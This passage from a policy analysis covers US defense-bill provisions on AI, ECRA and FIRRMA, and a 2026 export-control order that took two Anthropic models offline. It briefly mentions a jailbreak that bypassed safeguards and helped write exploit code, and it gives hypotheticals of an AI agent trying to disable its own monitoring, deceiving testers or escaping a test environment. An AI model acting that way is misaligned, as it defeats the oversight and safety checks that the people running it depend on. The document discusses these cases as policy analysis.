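| Policy for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies | 245, 1512, 1515, 1531, 1533, 6601, 6602, 6603, 6604 | 9 |
| Purchase condition | 1513, 1532 | 2 |
| Direct duty | Limits on American investment in foreign technology | 1 |

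One example of each type shows how much the wording differs:

- **Report:** Section 1542 adds "a review of investments in AI capabilities" to existing annual reports on cyber budgets, in the Congressional Research Service's summary.
- **Committee:** Section 1535 tells the defense secretary to "establish a steering committee on advanced artificial intelligence capabilities". The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of CSET's database of AI laws.
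- **Policy:** Section 1512 orders "a Department of Defense-wide policy" on AI cybersecurity, covering threats such as tampering and model theft, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) shows.
- **Purchase condition:** Section 1513 tells the department to "require covered entities to implement the best practices" in a new security framework. Covered entities are the department's AI contractors, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).
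- **Direct duty:** The investment provision requires "U.S. persons to notify the Secretary of transactions involving notifiable technologies", in CSET's summary. The Secretary here is the Treasury Secretary, and violators face civil penalties.

Sixteen of the 19 sections give instructions or powers only to government officials. Seven of those sixteen deal with reports, committees or pilots, and nine deal with internal policies. At least seven sections require a report, briefing or notice to Congress, but most of them also order something more substantial.

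Some of the sorting is debatable. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models, so it could count as a committee, but it also orders the defense secretary to carry out the assessments. CSET lists 37 AI sections, and the 18 not counted here could change the proportions. The count probably makes obligations on companies look more common than they are, because CSET chose its examples to show the variety of the act's provisions.

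None of the 19 sections requires a developer without a Pentagon contract to test a model, protect its weights or report an incident. The one direct duty applies to investors. Section 1532, one of the two purchase conditions, mainly keeps Chinese models such as DeepSeek out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the department.

### Model assessment and the steering committee

Two of the internal provisions deal with questions that also interest safety advocates: how to test a model (section 1533) and how to prepare for much more capable ones (section 1535).

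Section 1533 gives the Pentagon's chief AI officer a team drawn from across the department. The team must write a common framework for assessing models by June 1, 2027, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028. It must also brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

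A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, among other conditions. Systems still in research or testing do not count. So a battle-planning model with 40 users would not have to undergo the mandatory assessment, however powerful it was. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most capable systems may have only a few users. They also note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, while the framework is not due until 18 months after enactment.

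The section sets no passing score and does not bar the department from using a model that performs poorly. It could still affect developers indirectly. The framework must include documentation requirements for how models are developed, so a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon may eventually have to supply more records. The framework must also explain how the department can use other agencies' assessments, which could include tests by CAISI.

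Under Section 1535, the AI Futures Steering Committee must propose a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The committee must also study adversaries' plans and ways for humans to override AI. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

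Congress gave the committee a broad mandate but no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members include the deputy defense secretary and some of the most senior officers in the armed forces, who may be tempted to delegate the work to people with less authority. After the report is due, the committee continues until the end of 2027 but doesn't have to produce anything else.

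### The House's incident-reporting program

The House's FY2027 bill follows much the same pattern. The version passed in July would have the Pentagon update its autonomous-weapons policy, track Chinese AI capabilities and assess espionage risks to military AI data centers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House committee's June text also included pilot programs on data security for AI systems and on verifying that a human has authorized a consequential action.

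The most relevant measure for AI safety is a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections. A House Armed Services subcommittee's May draft set out how it would work, though later edits may have changed details:

1. The defense secretary would name an official to receive reports and would require prompt reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities.
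2. The official would sort each one by whether it needed a local, program-level or department-wide response.
3. For department-wide problems, the official would require a corrective plan and a check that the fixes were in place before operational use continued.
4. The secretary would send Congress an annual report from 2027 through 2031, with the number of reports and any recurring risks.

The draft's definition of an incident covers unintended harm, an AI system operating outside its approved limits, and behavior that could have caused significant harm but did not. If an AI agent on a Pentagon network tried to turn off its own monitoring and failed, officials would probably have to report the attempt.

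But the program covers only AI systems "within the Department of Defense". If a developer's unreleased model escaped from a test environment in its own laboratory, the developer would have nothing to report under the program unless the work was for the department. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's internal testing, would probably not have qualified.

The program could reach a developer that sells to the Pentagon, but only to a limited extent. The draft requires a way to obtain logs and information about models after an incident, which could mean asking the supplier, but it does not require the company to hand them over. The department would probably need to make this a condition of its contracts.

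The whistleblower protections are also limited, because the draft prohibits retaliation "by the Department" but not by a private employer. The department could not punish contractors or subcontractors for reporting problems in good faith, for example by taking action against their contract. But an engineer whose company fired her for reporting a flaw would have to look for protection in other laws.

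Several stand-alone bills would cover incidents in private industry. Only the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create a direct duty, requiring certain developers to report to the Commerce Department. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary program run by the federal standards agency. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also proposed a voluntary incident-reporting system, according to Lau and colleagues.

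### Why Congress favors this form

The simplest reason is jurisdiction. The armed services committees can order a Pentagon study on their own authority, but they would normally need the agreement of the commerce committees' leaders to impose a duty on every AI developer.

Internal provisions also cost little. Section 1535 could create a committee of very senior officials without new money because they already work for the department. A reporting duty on private developers would need agency staff to read the reports, investigate missing ones and defend penalties in court.

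Such provisions also attract little opposition. In July 2025, months before the final FY2026 negotiation, the House and Senate committees' bills already overlapped substantially on AI cybersecurity, data centers on military bases and the use of AI in training, according to the law firm Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025). Negotiators therefore had little reason to fight over these subjects.

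Akin also described a more contentious Senate amendment, from Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden, that would extend export controls to cover remote access to technology. A year later, Representative Mike Lawler was still trying to add the same idea to the FY2027 bill.

Companies have little reason to oppose an internal assessment, and some may welcome one. Section 1533 is partly meant to help the department develop or buy AI models quickly. A developer with a good product could expect a common assessment to make selling it easier than a separate review by each military service would.

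Bargaining probably also favors studies over binding rules. Suppose a senator proposes that every frontier developer report dangerous model behavior, and one committee leader refuses. Negotiators could offer the senator a Pentagon study of the problem instead, which would give the senator something to announce without imposing a new duty on the companies. Some studies plausibly originate this way, but it is hard to prove because the offers are private.

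The public evidence is suggestive. In July the House Rules Committee allowed Representative Vern Buchanan's proposal for a report on AI-powered attacks against military bases but not his proposal for a program to defend civilian infrastructure. Section 1513 does more than order a study, but it requires the department to weigh security against "slowing the development and deployment" of AI. Negotiators may have added that language to satisfy critics, or the original drafters may have wanted it.

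### The case that small provisions matter

Supporters argue that modest provisions create offices, definitions and evidence that a later Congress can use. ARI, which says it helped keep section 1533 in the bill during the negotiation, argues that the section gives AI oversight "a durable institutional footing" and will set precedents.

The claim about offices fits some provisions better than others. The model assessment team ends in 2030, but the defense secretary must first choose another part of the department to take over its work. The secretary must then report to Congress on the successor's activities at least once a year for three years. The steering committee has no successor, so its influence will depend on whether anyone acts on its report.

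Definitions in defense bills do last. Sections 1513, 1533 and 1535 all use a definition of AI from the FY2019 NDAA. Section 1513 also includes model weights in its definition of the technology that contractors must protect, and drafters of a wider security law could reuse that language. Section 1535 defines "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence, so a later law that applied to systems at that level would have to supply the harder definition itself.

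The evidence will be useful mainly for regulating the Pentagon. Annual incident reports could show which kinds of AI failure recur in military use and whether fixes work, but they would show much less about what a developer does before it sells a model. The House draft does not require the department to publish these reports, although the steering committee's unclassified findings must be public.

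### Three tests of the argument

Autonomous weapons provide the clearest AI example of Congress building on a reporting requirement. Basumallik and colleagues trace how defense bills increased the department's obligations under its policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09:

| Defense bill | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|
| FY2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive |
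| FY2025 | Annual reports through 2029 on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons |
| FY2026 | Written notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |
| FY2027, House committee version | An updated policy within a year that preserves human commanders' responsibility |
| FY2027, Senate committee version | A more detailed policy, with more minimum requirements set by Congress |

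Congress first asked about changes to the policy and later drafted parts of it. The reports gave committee members a regular reason to return to the subject, but may not have been the main cause of the FY2027 proposals. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic drew much more attention to autonomous weapons in 2026, and in June President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The FY2027 rules were not yet law in early December, and they would bind the department rather than weapons makers or AI developers.

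A study ordered by a defense bill can also lead to a duty on private companies, as one did in cybersecurity. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the FY2019 NDAA, and the commission's March 2020 report recommended a national law on reporting cyber incidents. Negotiators left such a measure out of the FY2022 defense bill, but Congress enacted one in a government spending package in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline.

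The law directs the federal cybersecurity agency to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The requirement depends on detailed regulations, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. A commission created by a defense bill helped produce this mandate, but the process took more than three years and required a different bill and probably a crisis. Supporters of a frontier AI rule could reasonably hope to repeat that success, but many generations of AI models would be released during a similar delay.

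Other provisions have led only to more studies, briefings or pilot programs. The House committee's FY2027 bill would modify and extend an existing pilot program that uses AI to plan aerial refueling. Extending it may be sensible because a longer trial can produce better evidence, but that does not turn the pilot into a requirement. Field reported in July that lawmakers fear the Pentagon has not used flexible powers Congress gave it in recent years.

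Of the provisions whose outcome is still unknown, the steering committee is the most important for advanced AI. By the end of June, there was no public sign that it existed. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that even one or two members of Congress could improve its chances of producing results by continuing to ask for briefings and hearings. If the report arrives on time, those members will have 11 months to press the department to act on it before the committee's authority expires.

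## What the 2018 export-control and investment laws show

The FY2019 NDAA, which created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, also contained two laws that regulate private companies. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department permanent power to require licenses for exports of sensitive technology. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) expands the government's power to review foreign investments in American companies. Unlike the NDAA's restrictions on buying Huawei equipment, both laws apply even to companies that have never sold anything to the Pentagon. They are the best precedent for using a defense bill to impose a duty directly on AI developers, but both depend on a foreign connection that many AI safety rules would lack.

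### How ECRA works

ECRA covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The previous law on these exports dated from 1979 and had expired. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2018), that "a series of temporary executive orders" had held the system together since 2001. ECRA replaced those orders with a permanent system, set out in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019):

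1. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, which can be goods, software or technology. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.
2. A company that wants to export an item checks whether it needs a license. The answer can depend on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use.
3. If it needs one, the company applies to Commerce, which charges no fee and consults other agencies. Congress asked for decisions within about 30 days.
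4. Commerce can approve the export, refuse it or approve it with conditions. A company that exports without a required license can face civil or criminal penalties.

Commerce can also tell a particular company that it needs a license, without first changing the published rules. Two commercial AI models went offline in June 2026 because of export-control law.

Most of ECRA wrote Commerce's existing practices into law, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. The main addition, section 1758, orders the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but missing from certain older control lists. Ed Royce, the California Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, mentioned AI as an example during the debate.

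Before controlling such a technology, officials must take public comments and consider how far other countries have developed it, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether they would stop it from spreading. Once a technology is controlled, Commerce must generally require a license to export it to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Congress let the executive branch decide which technologies to name.

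Suppose a small Ohio company with no defense contracts makes navigation software for robots. Commerce decides that the technology is essential to national security and restricts its export to China. The company now needs a license to send its source code to a customer in Shanghai. It also needs one to show the code to an engineer in its Ohio office who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, because ECRA treats the release of source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export. A Chinese colleague with a green card could read the code without a license, since the law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

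ECRA would not stop the company from using the software in Ohio or selling it to an American customer in Texas. It also would not require the company to test the software for safety.

### How FIRRMA works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury Department, that reviews deals for national-security risks. Before 2018 it could review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. A foreign investor could therefore buy a small stake in a startup and learn about its technology without a review.

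FIRRMA closed much of that gap. CFIUS can now review some smaller investments in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under U.S. Congress' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), such an investment qualifies if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

- Access to important technical information that is not public
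- A seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- A role in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

Suppose a Colorado startup that makes a critical type of sensor sells 5 percent of its shares to a foreign fund. CFIUS probably has no power to review the deal if the fund gets only the shares, but it can if the fund also gets to send an observer to board meetings, even though the fund doesn't control the startup.

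Before FIRRMA, companies could choose whether to notify CFIUS. The law made some filings mandatory, mainly when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor and the investor is buying a substantial interest in one of these sensitive businesses. CFIUS defines "substantial" by regulation, but a voting stake under 10 percent never counts. If a fund majority-owned by a foreign government bought 30 percent of the Colorado startup, the parties would very likely have to file. CFIUS can also require filings for other investments in companies with critical technologies and can penalize parties that fail to file.

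The mandatory filing is a declaration, usually no more than five pages. CFIUS has 30 days to respond and can ask for a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. An investigation can add 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. The government can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it.

The two laws are also linked, because any technology that Commerce controls under section 1758 automatically becomes a critical technology under FIRRMA. If Commerce controlled the Ohio company's navigation technology, a foreign investor who wanted a seat on the company's board could face a CFIUS review too.

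### The route into the defense bill

House Armed Services did not write either law. The House version of FIRRMA, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5841* (2018), went to five other committees when Representative Robert Pittenger, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it. Of those, Financial Services, which handled investment, and Foreign Affairs, which handled export controls, did most of the work.

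| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 17 | House Foreign Affairs took up the export-control bill, which it approved that month by voice vote |
| May 22 | House Financial Services approved FIRRMA 53-0, after four subcommittee hearings |
| June 18 | The Senate passed its defense bill, with its own version of FIRRMA inside |
| June 26 | The House passed FIRRMA as a separate bill, 400-2, with the export-control bill added |
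| June 27 | The House named negotiators from three outside committees for this part of the defense bill |
| July 23–25 | Negotiators filed their agreement, then had to revise and refile it |
| July 26 | The House passed the final defense bill, 359-54 |
| August 1 | The Senate passed it |
| August 13 | It became law |

The dates come mainly from the Congressional Research Service (2018), LegiScan's *US HB5841* (2018) and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018).

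The House's defense bill contained no similar investment provisions, according to the negotiators' explanation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). The House therefore relied on its separate bill in the negotiation. That bill was not formally part of the defense bill, but it gave House negotiators a detailed text that nearly every member had just voted for.

The chairs of three other committees with a claim to the subject (Oversight, Intelligence, and Energy and Commerce) sent the usual waiver letters on June 26. Energy and Commerce got three seats in the negotiation the next day. A week later, the House added members of the Judiciary, Budget and Oversight committees to negotiate individual sections (Congressional Record, *Appointment of Additional Conferees on H.R. 5515*, 2018).

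Three lawmakers who are now lead sponsors of the AI antitrust exemption were named to negotiate the 2018 defense bill or parts of it. Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, then in the House, were negotiators on the bill, and Bob Latta was one of the three Energy and Commerce members named to work on the investment provisions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018).

### What business won, and what changed in the negotiation

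The original FIRRMA went much further and would have let CFIUS review some transfers of American technology to foreign partners, including through joint ventures. Both chambers had removed that provision by late June, according to the trade alert *House Passes CFIUS Reform Bill* (2018). Section 1758 grew out of concerns about the provision, according to Akin Gump (2018). In effect, Congress moved the problem from investment reviews to export licensing. A company could plan a foreign joint venture without asking CFIUS, but it might need a license to share particular technologies with its partner.

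The final text also includes several exceptions that businesses would want. Under section 1758, Commerce need not require a license when a company sells a finished product with the technical information it normally gives customers, or when it contributes to industry standards. Under FIRRMA, a foreign investor can sit on an investment fund's advisory committee without triggering a review if an American manager runs the fund and the investor gets neither control nor sensitive technical information.

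It is hard to say how many of these changes came from company lobbying. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, thanked the private sector for helping shape the bill, but some lawmakers had their own reasons for the changes. Andy Barr, the Kentucky Republican whose subcommittee held the hearings, said earlier drafts would have duplicated other agencies' work.

Business did not get everything it wanted. The negotiators refused to create "white lists" of trusted investors from allied countries, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Reform Flies but With Clipped Wings* (2018). They also made the law broader in several ways than the version in the House Financial Services Committee's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018).

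| Question | House committee's version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose smaller investments can CFIUS review? | Those of investors tied to "countries of special concern", such as China | Those of foreign investors generally, within limits that CFIUS must set |
| Does a board seat count? | Not stated explicitly | Yes, and so does an observer's place |
| When must a foreign-government-backed investor file? | When the deal releases critical technology to it | When it buys a substantial interest in a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data |
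| How long does CFIUS have to answer a short filing? | 15 days | 30 days |

Representative Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, had warned that adversaries could too easily evade the House's list of countries. The final act largely followed the Senate's approach on that point and included the House's export-control reform.

Negotiation can therefore strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. But the 2018 talks were a formal conference that included members named from the committees that knew the subject. Congress has mostly used informal talks since then, and those committees now depend more on the armed services leaders to consult them.

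### Did committee agreement make the difference?

The 2018 record seems to show that a defense bill can regulate private companies if the committees responsible for the subject agree first. The House committees had held hearings, written the text and settled their jurisdictional claims before the final negotiation began. The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws had none of these advantages and failed.

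But agreement among committees alone is not enough. In 2026, the House Rules Committee refused to let members vote on adding the remote-access chip bill to the defense bill, even though House Foreign Affairs had approved the chip bill unanimously. By contrast, President Trump had signaled that he favored FIRRMA, according to JD Supra (2018), and the Senate had already put a version in its defense bill.

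The defense bill also did not create the agreement. Royce recalled that he and Sherman had held hearings on outdated export controls ten years earlier. Congress passed a defense authorization every year in between, so it had many chances to attach a new export-control law. It did so only in 2018, after members of both parties had become much more worried about Chinese investment and technology transfer.

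FIRRMA passed the House 400-2, so it had a reasonable chance of becoming law without the defense bill, although a single senator can hold up even a popular bill. The defense bill probably made passage faster and more certain, but we cannot tell whether it was necessary.

Committee agreement therefore looks close to necessary, and the defense bill was mainly a quick way to enact what the committees had agreed on. That is discouraging for supporters of a duty on frontier developers, because as of September 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not reached the stage that the export-control bill reached in April 2018. If Energy and Commerce approved the FRONTIER Act by a wide margin, the 2018 laws would be a much better guide to what might happen next.

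### The outbound-investment law of 2025

Congress later returned to a concern that the original FIRRMA had tried to address, the movement of American resources abroad. While FIRRMA covers foreign investment in the United States, the outbound-investment law in the FY2026 NDAA covers American investment abroad, especially in China.

The law's requirement to notify the Treasury Department is similar in form to what many AI safety advocates want. A rule requiring developers to report the theft of model weights could use much the same structure.

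The outbound law's passage also supports the lesson about committees, though less strongly. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair, supported it, but one chair's support does not prove that every responsible committee agreed in advance. The FY2026 negotiation was also informal, so there is no public list of negotiators like the one from 2018. The law is better evidence that Congress still puts direct duties in defense bills than of how committees reach agreement.

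### The foreign link

All three laws bind private parties, but each applies only when a foreign country or foreign person is involved.

| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | A similar act that it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Companies and people that export controlled items | An item leaves the country, or a foreign person gets the technology or source code | Using the same technology at home with American staff |
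| FIRRMA | The foreign investor and the American company | A foreign investor gains control or certain rights | Selling the same stake to an American investor |
| Outbound-investment law | American investors | An investment in certain foreign technologies | Investing in the same technology at home |

A duty to test a frontier model for deception would not depend on an export or a foreign investment. An American company could train the model in Virginia, test it with American staff and use it only in its own offices. The model could still deceive its testers or escape its test environment, and the danger would be the same if the company had no foreign investors or customers.

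The Constitution does not seem to be the obstacle. Congress can regulate commerce among the states as well as with foreign countries, and FIRRMA itself defines an American business as a person "engaged in interstate commerce". The foreign link matters more for politics and administration:

- **Votes:** Lawmakers can describe an export or investment rule as a cost imposed on China, even when American companies pay part of it. A testing rule openly imposes costs on American developers.
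- **Committees:** Exports and foreign investment belong to committees that regularly deal with national security. Rules for domestic products usually belong to the commerce committees.
- **Agencies:** In 2018, Commerce already licensed exports and CFIUS already reviewed deals, so Congress could expand systems that existed. No federal agency has comparable experience in licensing or inspecting frontier AI models. CAISI tests them, but by agreement with developers.
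- **Timing:** A sale or shipment gives the government a clear moment to step in. A model can become more dangerous gradually during training, although a bill can set a threshold based on computing power, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Some safety rules could themselves have a foreign link. For example, a rule requiring developers to protect model weights could help keep a Chinese spy from stealing American technology and sending it abroad. Such a rule would resemble existing export controls much more than a rule about deceptive behavior would. But ECRA mainly regulates deliberate transfers, so Congress would probably need to write a separate duty to prevent theft.

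ECRA also has a partial exception to its requirement of a foreign link. Americans, wherever they are, need a license for activities that may support the making or use of certain weapons, including chemical and biological ones. Commerce must refuse the license if the activity would contribute materially to such a weapon. The text does not always require a foreign customer, so a company that helped a group in Nevada build a biological weapon might be covered. The government could argue that releasing a model capable of giving the same help also counts. That would be an aggressive reading of a law whose stated purposes mostly concern exports and foreign policy, and it still would not create a general duty to test models or report incidents.

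The foreign link might be easier to satisfy for AI than for many other products. Large AI developers have customers around the world and often employ foreign researchers, so a license requirement could affect much of their business. ECRA also lets Commerce attach conditions to licenses, so Commerce could let a developer serve foreign customers only if the developer protected its model weights to a certain standard. The developer would probably store the weights it used for American customers in the same way, so the condition could improve security at home too.

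A company can avoid a condition on an export license, like a purchase condition, by giving up the business that triggers it. A developer with millions of foreign users would lose a lot of revenue that way, but it would lose little by not exporting a model it had not yet released. It could keep the model away from foreign staff and continue to use it internally. The Hugging Face break-in began during OpenAI's internal testing, so an export license for a finished product could have come too late to prevent it.

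## How export-control law took two commercial AI models offline in June 2026

The Commerce Department used ECRA against finished AI products in June 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on June 30.

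By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised the government closer cooperation. A law that Congress passed as part of a defense bill had therefore changed how a frontier developer behaved. But the order applied to only one company, and Commerce published no standard that other developers could follow.

### The shutdown and the reversal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

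| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 12 | Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models within hours |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department |
| June 18 | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government |
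| June 26 | Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, as reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the order treated users of the same service differently:

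| User | Would Anthropic need a license? |
|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No |
| Canadian citizen in Ohio with a green card | No |
| Canadian citizen in Ohio on a work visa | Yes |
| Canadian citizen in Toronto | Yes |
| US citizen visiting Toronto | Yes, read literally, because the order covered every foreign destination |
| Anthropic engineer in California on a work visa | Yes |

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many companies had built Anthropic's models into their own software, and a foreign employee could use one without logging in to Anthropic directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised such companies to check their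 internal tools, coding software and automated agents for hidden connections to the two models.

### The disputed danger

Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He gave the company no technical details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

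The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, said it could help make a cyber weapon work. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and had acted only after the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The Amazon researchers had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

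The company ran those tests itself, but it named the models, so other researchers could check the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also backed Anthropic in an open letter. The government has not published a comparable analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI, the department's model-testing office, handles such assessments.

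Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This concern fits the stated military-intelligence rationale better than the jailbreak does, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 stayed offline longer than the more powerful Mythos 5.

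### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. It also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

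Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- Early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before a broad release
- Quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- Staff and computing power for joint security research
- Work with other companies on a shared, voluntary testing standard

Some of this extended cooperation that had started nearly two years before the order, but Lutnick tied the reversal to the company's conduct. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 he cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols for releasing the models. In the June 30 letter he listed Anthropic's commitments to find and fix security risks, cooperate on release standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the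 license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

Sacks had described the same bargain while the models were offline, in a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), where he hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety issue and that "the export control is lifted". Congress wrote the law to control exports, but the license requirement worked mainly as leverage to get a safety fix.

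### Is-informed letters and the powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that Kessler runs, can send these letters privately. The company must then apply for a license or stop the exports.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters typically named specific customers, and Commerce often followed them with public rules. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

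Lutnick relied on section 1758 of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. Commerce had never used section 1758 before, according to an export-control expert cited by Reuters.

| | Section 1758 of ECRA | Section 744.22(b) of the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security | Items that might help foreign military intelligence |
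| Can Commerce act by letter? | Yes, as an interim control | Yes |
| Where does it apply? | Potentially anywhere | China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries |
| What must happen first? | Agencies identify the technology in a process that includes public comment | BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" |
| The main difficulty in June | Whether agencies had identified these models | Why a limit aimed at certain countries should cover the whole world |

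The order's critics mostly accept that Commerce can send is-informed letters. They dispute whether it could send this one.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to look for bugs in some code. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back an answer, but its weights never leave the server. Did Anthropic export the model?

The case against calling this an export is strong. Under the regulations, sharing something with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export only if it releases technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Those opinions remain on the BIS website,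 and companies still rely on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The House has also acted as if Commerce lacks this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Mike Lawler later tried to add to the FY2027 defense bill. The House would have had little reason to pass the act if existing law covered remote access.

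The government's best argument is that the model's answers can themselves be exports. Export controls cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so information needed to develop or use those tools can count as controlled technology. If Fable 5 wrote working attack instructions for the programmer in Toronto, Anthropic would arguably have exported the instructions. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is plausible, but it most naturally supports limits on dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, the government would also need to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.

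The government could also argue that access may eventually transfer some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, if a foreign company trains its own model on Fable 5's answers. However, under the regulations, giving a foreign person in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, there is no good reason to treat access to a model more strictly.

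Some Anthropic engineers work directly with the model weights, and showing the weights to an engineer on a work visa probably counts as a release of technology. Commerce could therefore have had authority over part of Anthropic's staff but not over its ordinary users.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

A release counts as an export only if the thing released is controlled. Commerce normally identifies controlled items in a published list. A Biden administration rule added the weights of some advanced models to that list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. So Lutnick had no working list entry for advanced AI models. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

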